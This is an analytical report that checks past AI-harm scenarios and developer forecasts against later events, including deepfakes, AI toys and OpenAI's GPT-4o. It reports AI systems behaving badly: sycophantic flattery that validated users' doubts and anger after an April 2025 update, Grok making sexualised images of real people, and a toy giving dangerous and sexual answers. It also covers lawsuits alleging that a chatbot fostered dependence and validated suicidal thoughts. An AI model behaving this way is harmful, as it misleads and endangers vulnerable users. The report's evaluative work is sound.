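The clearest differences were between the three groups in the news survey. News consumers wrote most about the well-being of readers and whether anyone could trust what they read. Worries about hackers came mainly from technology developers, while content creators gave the most varied account of how journalism could get worse. All three groups wrote about jobs, politics and social division, which were already in the headlines. Writers from Poland wrote about Russia's war against Ukraine and the disinformation around it. People seem to add most from their own work and surroundings, as the teenagers did when they worried about their parents reading medical notes.

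These differences come partly from the study's design, because Kieslich and colleagues told each group whether to make the main character a consumer, a creator or a developer. A developer writing about a developer will put more technology in the story. Asking some developers to write about a consumer would show how much of the difference came from the writers.

The evidence from the chatbot survey is weaker. White participants described harms more often than other participants did (59% against 44%). People who had experienced more discrimination described benefits less often (39% against 51%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Kieslich and colleagues say their sample was too small for firm conclusions. They also tested nine characteristics, such as age and income, against both benefits and harms. At the usual 5% threshold, 18 tests would produce about one significant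 result by chance on average, and the difference by race was the only one they found.

In the legal survey, the researchers wanted to compare professionals with ordinary citizens, and Europeans with Americans. The EU's AI Act regulates some legal uses as high-risk, while the US has no equivalent federal law. Each group had only 25 people. If 5% of American lawyers would write about a certain harm, there is about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) that none of the 25 does, so a harm could easily be missing from one group's stories by luck.

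### What a large survey adds to coverage

For a harm register, one mention is enough. Malicious use may be rare in Li and colleagues' answers, but a team that read every answer could still put it on the list. This is the main advantage of a survey over a workshop. Suppose 2% of people would think of a certain harm. The chance that at least one person names it depends on how many people answer:

| People answering the same question | Chance that at least one names the harm |
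|---|---|
| 16 | 28% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 106 | 88% |
| 480 | More than 99% |

A large sample helps much less if the researchers divide it among many scenarios. Li and colleagues had 960 participants but only about 20 for each version of a scenario, so participants could easily miss a harm specific to the nut allergy. Their design is good for comparing situations, but a team that wants a full list of harms for one product would do better to give everyone the same situation, though precision will probably fall as more people add unusual ideas.

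More participants can't make up for a narrow question, or for a harm that nobody in the sample knows about. Kieslich and colleagues used an online panel to recruit all the participants who wrote about chatbots. They point out that the panel excludes people with poor digital skills, who may have particular trouble with chatbots. They also removed stories that seemed to have been written by AI, which was sensible but could have excluded some people who wrote their own.

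The stories could still be useful in a dated test like the one proposed for language models. The news stories date from the summer of 2023 and are set in 2028, and Mun and colleagues have published all their participants' responses. The legal stories will need particular care, because in 2023 a New York court had already punished lawyers for citing invented cases.

Kieslich and colleagues call for validation of the news scenarios. They suggest asking experts or members of the public to rate how plausible, severe and likely the effects are. These ratings would help sort the scenarios, but they would only add more opinions.

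### Why a likelihood rating isn't a frequency

Li and colleagues' participants thought most of the failures and consequences were likely. They rated physical harms, such as injury and death, as less likely than other kinds, though these ratings don't measure how often people are hurt. The lower ratings agree with the researchers' earlier analysis, in which physical harms were the least common type in reported incidents. The researchers also suggest that people see these harms as more serious and may use AI more cautiously when someone could get hurt.

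People can rate the same harm differently because "likely" doesn't specify a number of uses or a period of time. If a chatbot includes nuts in one of every 100,000 nut-free recipes, and people ask for 10 million such recipes a year, it will make the mistake about 100 times a year. The correct answer is "very likely" if the question is whether this will happen in the real world, and "very unlikely" if the question is whether it will happen at tonight's dinner. Li and colleagues' longer format is closer to the first question and their shorter format to the second, so the ratings from the two formats can't be compared directly.

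The second rating in the shorter format is also conditional, because participants had to assume the failure had already happened. As with the steps in the Bramble story, the chance of the harm is the product of the two probabilities. If a participant answers "somewhat likely" both times and means 60% each time, the chance of the harm is 36%.

The way researchers present a risk may change the rating as well. Li and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 survey by Jan Tolsdorf and colleagues, whose participants rated most risks from chatbots as unlikely. Li's team thinks its scenarios made the risks easier to relate to, and so perhaps made the measurement more realistic. But the forecasters in Istanbul also gave higher estimates when the event came with a story, and the story misled them. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone which survey was closer to the truth.

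Measuring how often AI tools fail requires counting their failures. In a 2024 test that Kieslich and colleagues describe in their legal study, Magesh and colleagues put legal questions to several AI tools. The best specialised tool hallucinated in 17% of queries, and GPT-4 gave inaccurate answers in 43%. These figures cover older systems and one set of questions, but they are based on counted answers. Li and colleagues could add a question about frequency to their survey by asking respondents to estimate how many of 1,000 people who request a nut-free recipe will get one containing nuts. They could then send 1,000 such requests to a real chatbot and compare the results with the estimates.

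## Scenarios of smart homes, connected toys and deepfakes checked against later events

Some scenarios about consumer technology are now old enough to check, including three sets about smart homes, talking toys and deepfakes (realistic fake videos, recordings or images made with AI), all of which later became common. A scorer can compare each set with later events by the kind of harm, how it happened, whom it affected and how often.

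### Smart homes as imagined in 2005

In 2005 and 2006 the European research project SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) wrote four "dark scenarios". "Ambient intelligence" meant homes, clothes and streets full of networked sensors that adapt to the people around them. In 2014 Amazon released its first Echo speaker, which made voice assistants popular.

*Dark scenarios* (2010), a chapter in a book edited by David Wright and others, contains the stories and explains how the team wrote them. The researchers had noticed that most existing scenarios described how pleasant such a future would be. They held a workshop with outside experts, agreed on four plots and checked each draft twice. In a "technology check" they asked whether the devices were probable, and in a "reality check" they looked for press reports of similar events.

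One story follows the Sebastiani family through a bad day. Paul is at work when he gets an intruder alarm, finds that his home cameras have stopped working and receives a message offering to restore his house systems if he clicks a link. Meanwhile, his teenage son Ricardo has slipped into Paul's study because a folded carpet kept the door from closing. Ricardo fools the iris scanner with a print-out of his father's eye and spends 200 euros of Paul's money. Paul also misses a promotion because the police have asked his employer for data about him, apparently after matching him to a criminal profile.

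In one story, Paul's wife Maruja is wearing a borrowed blouse with a radio tag in it. A gang reads the tag, hacks the shop's customer records and burgles the flat of the friend who bought the blouse, wrongly assuming that the friend is out. In another story, a young hacker turns all the traffic lights at a junction in Florence green, and a coach full of pensioners crashes. One passenger dies because her outdated health monitor misses her internal injuries.

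| In the stories | Closest later event | Kind of harm | Mechanism | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailers shut Paul out of his home security system | A hacker gets into a family's Ring camera and demands a ransom | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ricardo fools an iris scanner and spends his father's money | A six-year-old in Dallas orders a dollhouse through the family's Echo | Yes | No | Yes |
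| Police look into Paul because he fits a profile | Google's software flags a father for photos he took for his son's doctor | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A rescue centre sends the fire brigade to a coach that isn't on fire | iPhones report car crashes from roller coasters and ski slopes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Burglars use a clothing tag to choose a flat | No well-known case | No | No | No |
| A hacker changes traffic lights and a passenger dies | No well-known case | No | No | No |

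The US Federal Trade Commission described the ransom demand in its 2023 complaint against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The mechanism only partly matches Paul's story, because the hacker threatened to hurt the family, while Paul's blackmailers had disabled his house. The dollhouse arrived in 2017 because the Echo took orders from anyone who spoke to it. Improving iris scanners in response to Ricardo's story would not have prevented that order, but a company that had asked more generally how children might spend their parents' money could have required a PIN.

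Four matches out of six would be a misleading score, because the stories contain dozens of mishaps and these six are among the easiest to check. Many of the others have no well-known real counterpart. In one, an airport lounge turns away a politician because he has switched off his sensors. In another, almost 50,000 people are evacuated from a concert after a loud bang, partly because only some of their devices receive a message telling them not to panic.

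One fictional mishap with no known real counterpart may well be happening unreported. Maruja's shopping software misunderstands her request for a funny present and displays a sexual video advertisement during her business presentation. Her company automatically produces minutes from audio recordings of meetings, so the minutes leave out the advertisement, and her boss concludes that she prepared badly. Many offices now use AI to write their minutes, and an employee judged on an incomplete summary might never find out.

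The SWAMI stories also missed several problems with voice assistants. In 2018 an Echo recorded a couple in Portland, Oregon, and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon staff were listening to customers' recordings to improve the software. In 2021 Alexa, the Echo's assistant, suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. The software in the stories also makes bad suggestions, but they are embarrassing or annoying, such as a Chinese restaurant for someone who dislikes Chinese food. The serious harm in the stories comes mostly from criminals, hackers and dishonest employees.

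The researchers recognised that people in the same household can invade each other's privacy, which they called the "little brother" phenomenon, but their example was a teenager who wanted films and gambling. By 2018 The New York Times had reported that abusive partners were using thermostats, locks and lights to frighten and control their victims. The stories were right that someone in the household could misuse a smart home, but wrong about who it would be and how much harm they could do.

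The reality check makes the matches less impressive. A footnote to the traffic story is about hackers who had already manipulated American traffic lights, and a footnote to Paul's trouble with the police is about a nun on a terrorist watch list. The researchers described the blackmail as "an existing crime in new clothes". Moving known crimes into new devices is a sensible way to write scenarios, but it means many of the matches show old harms continuing. The book version also cites a document from May 2007, so strict scoring should use the project's earlier reports.

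At a broad enough level, the project could hardly have been wrong. *x ray ayes*, a post on the design writer John Thackara's website, lists the project's five main threats as surveillance, spamming, identity theft, malicious attacks and the digital divide. The Portland recording and the Ring hackers both fit this list, as would almost any misuse of a connected device, but the incident with the coin and the plug doesn't fit any of the five.

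SWAMI's story about a data theft in 2017 is the closest match in date but the least informative. In the story, three employees steal data from a company that compiles personal information on millions of people, and the company tells nobody for weeks. In 2017, thieves stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, which waited about six weeks after discovering the theft before telling the public. But these thieves were outsiders who had exploited unpatched software, and the matching year was a coincidence.

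### Children, connected gadgets and AI toys

The SWAMI researchers started from technology and expert opinion. Knowles, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *A Scenario-Based Methodology for Exploring Risks*, started from what children wanted. They taught 57 children aged 9 to 11 to program the BBC micro:bit, a small circuit board for schools, and asked them to draw something they would love to build. The drawings and other children's projects fell into three groups, which the researchers called assistance, play and companionship. The researchers worked out how a child could really build such things, and asked two child safety organisations how a predator might exploit them. They then wrote a story for each group:

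- Maia, who is 11, hides a pressure sensor under her parents' mattress so that she and her sister will know when it's safe to go downstairs for a midnight feast.
- Troy, who is 13, wires the door of his shed to give his brother an electric shock. He then films his sister secretly and threatens to post the video if she tells their mother.
- Freya, who is 12, lonely and bullied, builds a talking toy shark called Sharkie, which answers her questions using a search engine. A stranger calling themselves IoTFriend helps her add a GPS tracker, supposedly so that they can rescue her from bullies.

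Freya's story is the closest to the AI toys now in shops, although she built her toy herself. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested several of these toys for its November 2025 report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One of them, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail. PIRG also found toys that acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to go. FoloToy took Kumma off sale but brought it back later in November.

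Knowles and colleagues were right about which children would be affected and what they would want. One child told them that a micro:bit could be programmed "to be your friend if you don't have any". Their final checklist for designers includes questions about whether a technology appeals to emotionally vulnerable children and whether it isolates them. These are good questions to ask about a toy that encourages a child to keep talking. But they aren't predictions, so later events can't prove them wrong. And because PIRG's testers were adults, their results don't show that any child became isolated.

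The scenario mostly got the mechanism of harm wrong. Freya is in danger from a person who uses the toy to find her, whereas Kumma itself produced the unsuitable answers. Knowles and colleagues came closest when they discussed My Friend Cayla, a real talking doll that Germany had banned. An attacker could take over its Bluetooth connection and control what it said, or tamper with its list of banned words. Kumma gave its unsuitable answers without any tampering, so better encryption wouldn't have prevented them.

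Other parts of the paper came even closer. Sharkie reads out results from a search engine, so Freya could have asked it about matches and heard an answer. The researchers' analysis of her story covers strangers, unsafe code and stolen data, but not what Sharkie might say to her. Their discussion of Maia describes a real online game from 2017 that told young girls to turn on the gas at night so that they would become fairies. Several girls were badly burned. If the team had written a story in which Sharkie gave those instructions, they would have had a good test for Kumma six years early. A workshop could deliberately combine stories in this way, asking whether the product in one could cause the harm in another.

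The worries Knowles and colleagues had about data match later events more closely. They asked whether children would know when they were producing data and where it was going, and warned that an outside company whose security was unknown could expose children to predators. In January 2026, Wired reported that Bondu, the maker of a talking toy dinosaur, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations open to anyone with a Google account. But the Cayla doll had already made poor security in toys well known, so this counts as a repeated harm.

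There are no well-known real cases like Maia's mattress sensor, Troy's electrified door, or the kidnapping of a child like Freya with the help of her own toy. A kidnapping would probably make the news, so the lack of reports is some evidence that this harm is rare. It is weaker evidence for the other two, because parents who found a sensor under their mattress would be unlikely to tell a journalist. PIRG's results aren't incidents by the usual definition, since no child relied on the answers. A strict scorer would therefore find very few recorded harms from AI toys to compare with the stories.

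Knowles and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some risks. Teachers supervised the sessions, and one scolded a boy who wanted to build a missile that would seek out President Trump, so he had to think of something else. The researchers suspected that other children were censoring themselves too. No story involved abuse by an adult the child knows. The makers of the micro:bit already knew about most, and perhaps all, of the risks the researchers found. The researchers planned to use later failures of children's devices as evidence that their checklist included the right questions. Kumma is useful evidence of that kind, but it also suggests adding a question about what the device itself might say.

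### Eight election deepfakes

The deepfake scenarios are the easiest to check because they name an election. Nicholas Diakopoulos and the ethicist Deborah Johnson published seven in Nieman Lab's *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (2019), almost 17 months before the vote. Their paper *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes* (2019) had eight. ViSmedia's *The Real Threat of Fake Faces* quotes one that was not among the original seven, about a satirical show whose viewers make fake videos of the candidates.

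The writers aimed for events that were plausible with the technology of the time. They varied who made each fake, why, in what medium and how close to polling day, so each story has its own mechanism that a scorer can look for in later events.

| Scenario for the 2020 election | Closest later event | Year | Deepfake used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satirical show's viewers make fake videos of candidates | The creators of *South Park* release an online comedy with a fake Donald Trump | 2020 | Yes |
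| A veterans' group invents battle footage to praise Seth Moulton | Trump supporters share fake pictures of him with Black voters | 2024 | Yes |
| Trump's staff fake a video of Elizabeth Warren insulting white men | A fake video shows a Chicago candidate, Paul Vallas, making light of police killings | 2023 | Yes |
| Fake witnesses describe affairs with Pete Buttigieg | A fake former pupil accuses Tim Walz of abuse | 2024 | Probably |
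| A fake Al Sharpton sends Black voters to the wrong polling places | Calls in a fake Joe Biden voice tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote | 2024 | Yes |
| A fake recording has Bernie Sanders insulting Iowans | A fake recording has Keir Starmer swearing at his staff | 2023 | Yes |
| A foreign power threatens voters with fake sexual images of them | Iran sends threatening emails to Democratic voters | 2020 | No |
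| A fake recording suggests that a journalist helped Biden cheat in a debate | A fake recording has a Slovak party leader and a journalist discussing how to rig an election | 2023 | Yes |

Precision is 1/8, or about 0.13, if a match must involve a deepfake in the 2020 election, and the one match is a comedy. It rises to 8/8 for the same stories if any later election in any country counts, with or without a deepfake. The second rule is far too easy to satisfy, because almost any political trick will match something in several years of elections around the world.

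The stricter score fits what people saw at the time. In October 2020, *Deepfake democracy* (Puutio, 2020) still said that deepfakes could have an "unprecedented impact" on that election. The same month, the American broadcaster NPR asked where they all were. Some of the imagined deceptions did happen, but with older methods. Iran, posing as a far-right group, sent emails threatening people who didn't vote for Trump. In Detroit, recorded phone calls told residents that voting by post would help the police and debt collectors find them. A company or election office that had prepared for lies told to voters, rather than only buying software to detect deepfakes, would have been ready for both.

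By 2024, technology could do what several of the stories had imagined. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* describes the New Hampshire calls, which reached thousands of Democrats in January of that year. The calls match the Sharpton story in the kind of harm and in the use of a trusted person's voice. But they came by phone, addressed nobody by name and discouraged people from voting instead of sending them to the wrong place.

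The effects of the fake videos are harder to match than the events themselves. In the scenario, Warren's fake video produces a record turnout on the right. India Currents' *Deepfakes go viral* implies that the fake Vallas video had a similar effect, saying that "the damage was done" and that he lost to Brandon Johnson. But the video appeared just before the first round of voting in February 2023, in which Vallas came first. He lost the run-off five weeks later. The Cairo Review says, more cautiously, that the effect of deepfakes on the 2024 US election is difficult to quantify.

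The stories also gave a skewed picture of what people would use political deepfakes for. Only the Moulton story has a deepfake meant mainly to flatter a candidate. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, many real ones try to improve a politician's reputation, and others support a cause or teach viewers about deepfakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no intent to deceive in half of their cases, which came from elections around the world. They also thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

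Diakopoulos and Johnson could reply that they wrote the stories to make such events less likely. California restricted deepfakes of candidates in October 2019, and Facebook and Twitter announced rules against deceptive ones early in 2020. Any of these measures could have deterred someone, but they didn't stop ordinary misleading clips, which were common, and the tools for making convincing fakes became much cheaper after 2020. The cost of making convincing fakes therefore seems a better explanation for the quiet election than prevention, although nobody can rule prevention out.

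### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok episode

The most common harm from deepfakes was already visible when the election stories came out. The New Statesman notes that deepfakes emerged from pornography. Deeptrace, a company that tracked them, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and found that 96% were pornographic. Almost all the people in the pornographic ones were women, who hadn't consented. Assuming that this would continue would have been enough to forecast the main harm correctly.

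Two of the election stories contain sexual material, but only as a way to influence voters. In one, men falsely claim to have slept with Buttigieg so that evangelical Christians will turn against him. In the story about the foreign power, voters receive fake pictures of themselves at an orgy with minors, with a threat to publish the pictures if they vote. Diakopoulos and Johnson's main categories are harms to voters who see deepfakes, harms to candidates and campaigns, and threats to the integrity of elections. Harm to a private person whose face appears in a sexual image doesn't fit easily into any of these unless the image is connected with a vote.

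Stories about elections leave out most victims of deepfakes. That is not a fault in a paper about elections, but it matters if a company uses such stories to decide what might go wrong with an image generator.

The story about the threatened voters closely matches the method of real crimes, but not their motive or victims. In the story, attackers take ordinary photos from people's Facebook and Instagram pages, put their faces into sexual scenes and send them the results privately to frighten them. In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were doing almost the same thing, usually to get money or real sexual images. They were targeting children and adults with no connection to an election.

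In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature in January after several governments objected.

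| | Threatened voters in the 2019 story | Grok episode |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Fake sexual images of real people, used to keep them from voting | Fake sexual images of real people, used to humiliate them or for amusement |
| Mechanism | Attackers put faces from social media into sexual scenes | Users ask a chatbot to alter photos on social media |
| People affected | Voters in swing states | Mostly women, and some children |
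| Frequency | A few targeted groups, once | About 3 million images in 11 days |

A register entry based on the 2019 story could have described a user giving the system an ordinary photo of someone and asking for a sexual version. Any tester could have tried that request on Grok before release. The entry would have been useful even though it gave the wrong motive for the attack, because the software would need to refuse the request whatever the motive.

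The stories gave almost no help in predicting how often each harm would occur. A reader who judged by the number of stories would have expected election tricks to be far more common than sexual abuse. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political cases from 2024, whereas Grok produced far more sexualised images than that every minute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts reported cases and the second is an estimate from a sample of images, some of which may show people who agreed or don't exist. But the difference is so large that no reasonable correction would reverse it.

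### Choosing cases and judging matches

These three sets are a biased sample. People remember scenarios about smart homes, toys and deepfakes partly because those subjects later made the news, and a set about a product that failed would attract less attention. Many other sets could be checked. SAPIENT's *Engaging Stakeholders* (2012) includes surveillance at the 2022 football World Cup and personalised advertising on 23 March 2022. *D1.2 SIS scenarios* contains five stories about 2025, on subjects including the care of older people and information warfare. A researcher could avoid choosing favourites by drawing sets at random from the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues collected, and only then checking what happened next.

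Even a random sample of three scenario sets would be too small to estimate a success rate. If all three had foreseen the main harm in their field, the true rate among all scenario sets could still be as low as 37% by the usual 95% standard, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Counting each event in the stories separately would increase the sample size but add little information, because one team with one set of worries wrote all the events in each set.

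Scorers could also disagree about which events match a story. One who thinks deepfakes are essential to the story about the foreign power will reject the Iranian emails, while one who cares about frightened voters will accept them. The father whom Google flagged is an equally doubtful match for Paul, because his trouble began with photographs and Paul's began with a profile. The people who decide what counts as a match for each story should therefore not have seen the later events.

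None of the three teams attached a probability to a story, so nobody can check whether the events they thought more likely happened more often. The Atlantic Council (2024) came closer by having people rate hypothetical election risks from generative AI by likelihood and impact. It also discussed the subject with experts on 31 January 2024, before most of that year's elections. Researchers could compare the ratings with what happened. Chatbot developers' own forecasts would also suit this check, because they concern particular products with known release dates.

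## Chatbot developers' forecasts checked against what happened

OpenAI has twice published its worries about a model and later explained what went wrong. Around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, its staff tried to work out how people would misuse the model. In 2024 they described what testers had noticed about GPT-4o. These forecasts came from risk analysis and expert testing, not design fiction, but the forecasters knew how the models worked and could try them out, which the bus driver in the Bramble workshop couldn't do with Bramble. Outsiders may have little chance of working out the technical side of a harm that people in that position failed to imagine. A better story would probably not have helped much when they imagined a harm and it happened anyway.

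### Preparing for political disinformation

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting developers and researchers build its language model GPT-3 into their own software. The company had worked with outside experts to study influence operations, in which a government or another group secretly spreads misleading political content, and had paid them particular attention. It designed its first usage rules and detection systems around the risks that research had suggested, including political disinformation and, for its programming model Codex, malware.

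OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". The company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. These included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI's staff also misjudged how influence operations, the harm they had prepared for most, would use GPT-3. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier operations, so OpenAI at first concentrated on long texts and limited how much the model could write at a time. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. By 2022 the staff thought that short posts, which can draw attention to misleading content, might be the greater danger. Length limits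 do little to prevent such posts, since someone promoting a miracle pill may need only two sentences, but they do hinder customers who want to write reports.

It's hard to say how wrong OpenAI's forecast was, because the company didn't publish a count for each kind of misuse. It may have caught a smaller share of propagandists than of spammers, since propagandists try to stay hidden and spammers have to advertise. Its early precautions, including a waiting list, may also have deterred some propagandists. But OpenAI had set up its detection systems to look for the misuse it expected, and its staff still found plenty of other kinds, which makes their surprise more convincing.

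The main fear eventually came true. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations that had used its models to write short comments and longer articles. The company saw no sign that using the models had greatly increased the operations' audience. Someone who scored the prediction on events up to March 2022 might have found no match, but would have accepted it after the 2024 announcement, at least for the kind of harm.

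According to OpenAI, its staff hadn't anticipated some of the misuse, and had anticipated the rest without expecting it to be so common. They didn't say which examples were which. They had probably anticipated medical spam but underestimated it, since spam is an old problem and OpenAI limited how fast customers could use GPT-3 partly to curb it. The staff also wrote that such examples hadn't featured "as prominently" as influence operations in their first assessments, which suggests that they had considered at least some of them but given them less attention.

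OpenAI staff's initial, mistaken view of GPT-3 as an internal research project may have contributed. It led them to filter toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than they might have. People who think of a model as research have little reason to picture its customers, just as workshop participants can't criticise a feature that isn't in the story. Academic tests didn't help much either, because their prompts often differed in style from what real users typed, and some left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be linked with misuse.

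### A warning about emotional reliance

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, at first without its new voice features. It published its safety findings that August in the *GPT-4o System Card*, when only a small group of users had the new voice mode. The findings were therefore an early forecast for voice, but they came three months after the model's text release.

Some testers had talked to the model as if they were attached to it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI's staff wrote that these cases "appear benign" but called for more research into longer-term effects. They thought people might form social relationships with the model and need less human company, which could help lonely users but harm healthy relationships. They also thought its ability to remember details about a user could lead to dependence, a worry that some members of the public had included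 in their own stories about chatbots.

This forecast was right about the kind of harm but less accurate about the details. The staff thought the human-like voice might increase the risk, whereas the best-known later cases involve typed messages. They also noted that the model was deferential, but their example was that users could interrupt it, which would be rude with a person. In this part of the card, they didn't consider what might happen if the model also deferred to someone's false or dangerous beliefs.

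OpenAI did much less about emotional reliance than about other risks in the GPT-4o system card. For example, it trained the model to refuse to guess things like a speaker's intelligence from their voice, and correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. It also ran a study with more than 3,800 participants to test whether the voice mode could change people's political preferences. Persuasion was one of four risks for which a high score would have delayed the release. The others were cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The card gives no safeguard, score or limit for emotional reliance, only an intention to study it further.

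### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

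OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour answers that agree with the user. This and several other changes had each looked like an improvement, but the staff's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

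OpenAI had several sources of evidence before the release:

| Check | What it measured | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
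| Expert testers talking to the model | How its behaviour felt in practice | Some thought it was slightly off; some worried about tone and style |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process didn't include one | No result |

The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy. But OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but almost nine months after the system card, their work still wasn't part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

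The update had good results, but a few experts felt uneasy about it. The company released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

He seems to be right, because the A/B test was a poor way to catch this failure. Asking people whether they like an answer will reveal answers that annoy them, but many people enjoy flattery, so their approval may rise as sycophancy gets worse. A small trial will also miss rare harms. If the update pushed one user in 50,000 into a crisis, a trial with 50,000 people would include about one such user, who might well have clicked thumbs-up. Among 500 million users, there would be 10,000.

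Still, OpenAI can't hold back every update that makes someone uneasy. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how the testers had felt about the others. The precision of their warnings was 0.2 if they were uneasy about all five and only one turned out badly, or 1 if they were uneasy only about the bad one. A company that recorded vague warnings as well as specific ones could calculate this figure and use it to decide how much weight to give the next warning.

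OpenAI's staff had also misjudged how people were using ChatGPT. They wrote that people had started asking it for "deeply personal advice" much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main concern at the time. The change in use made excessive praise more harmful, because overpraising someone's essay is a nuisance, but praising their decision to stop taking their medication could be dangerous.

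The episode only partly matches the system card's warning. Flattery may encourage dependence, but the two aren't the same, and a few days is a short time for anyone to become dependent. In response, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when test scores looked good.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) say they filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April. The parents allege that during months of conversations GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". The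 parents also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already had the technology to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death and said in its reply to the suit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. If his parents' allegations are true, OpenAI left a serious problem in place when it went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o. On the day they sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It had foreseen that people in crisis would ask ChatGPT about suicide and had tested for that, but it seems to have been less prepared for a conversation that went on for months.

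The Tech Justice Law Project and another group filed seven more lawsuits on 6 November 2025, for the families of people who had died by suicide and for survivors who say ChatGPT caused their delusions. In December, Fortune (2025) reported a suit over the death of Suzanne Adams, aged 83. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate claims that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and helped direct them at her.

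In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion that led to the order described eight of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five of those eight as wrongful-death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

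Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs filed five suits in the same week. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe despite warnings from whistleblowers and others that should have made the dangers clear. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to keep people using ChatGPT and make them dependent on it.

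One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If they are right, serious failures were still happening a year after OpenAI promised to change its release process.

In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Her death shouldn't count as a match for the warning about emotional reliance, because bad medical advice can kill someone who has no attachment to a chatbot.

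By 1 December 2026, a single judge, Ethan Schulman, was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which matters because strict product liability can make a company responsible for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

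Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* describes an earlier case, in which another federal judge allowed most of a mother's claims over her son's death against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither the rulings nor the settlement established that a chatbot caused a death.

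The number of deaths among users can't establish it either. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Saved conversations are better evidence because they show what ChatGPT wrote to someone before they died. But they can't show what that person would have done without it, and ChatGPT may also have helped other people stay alive.

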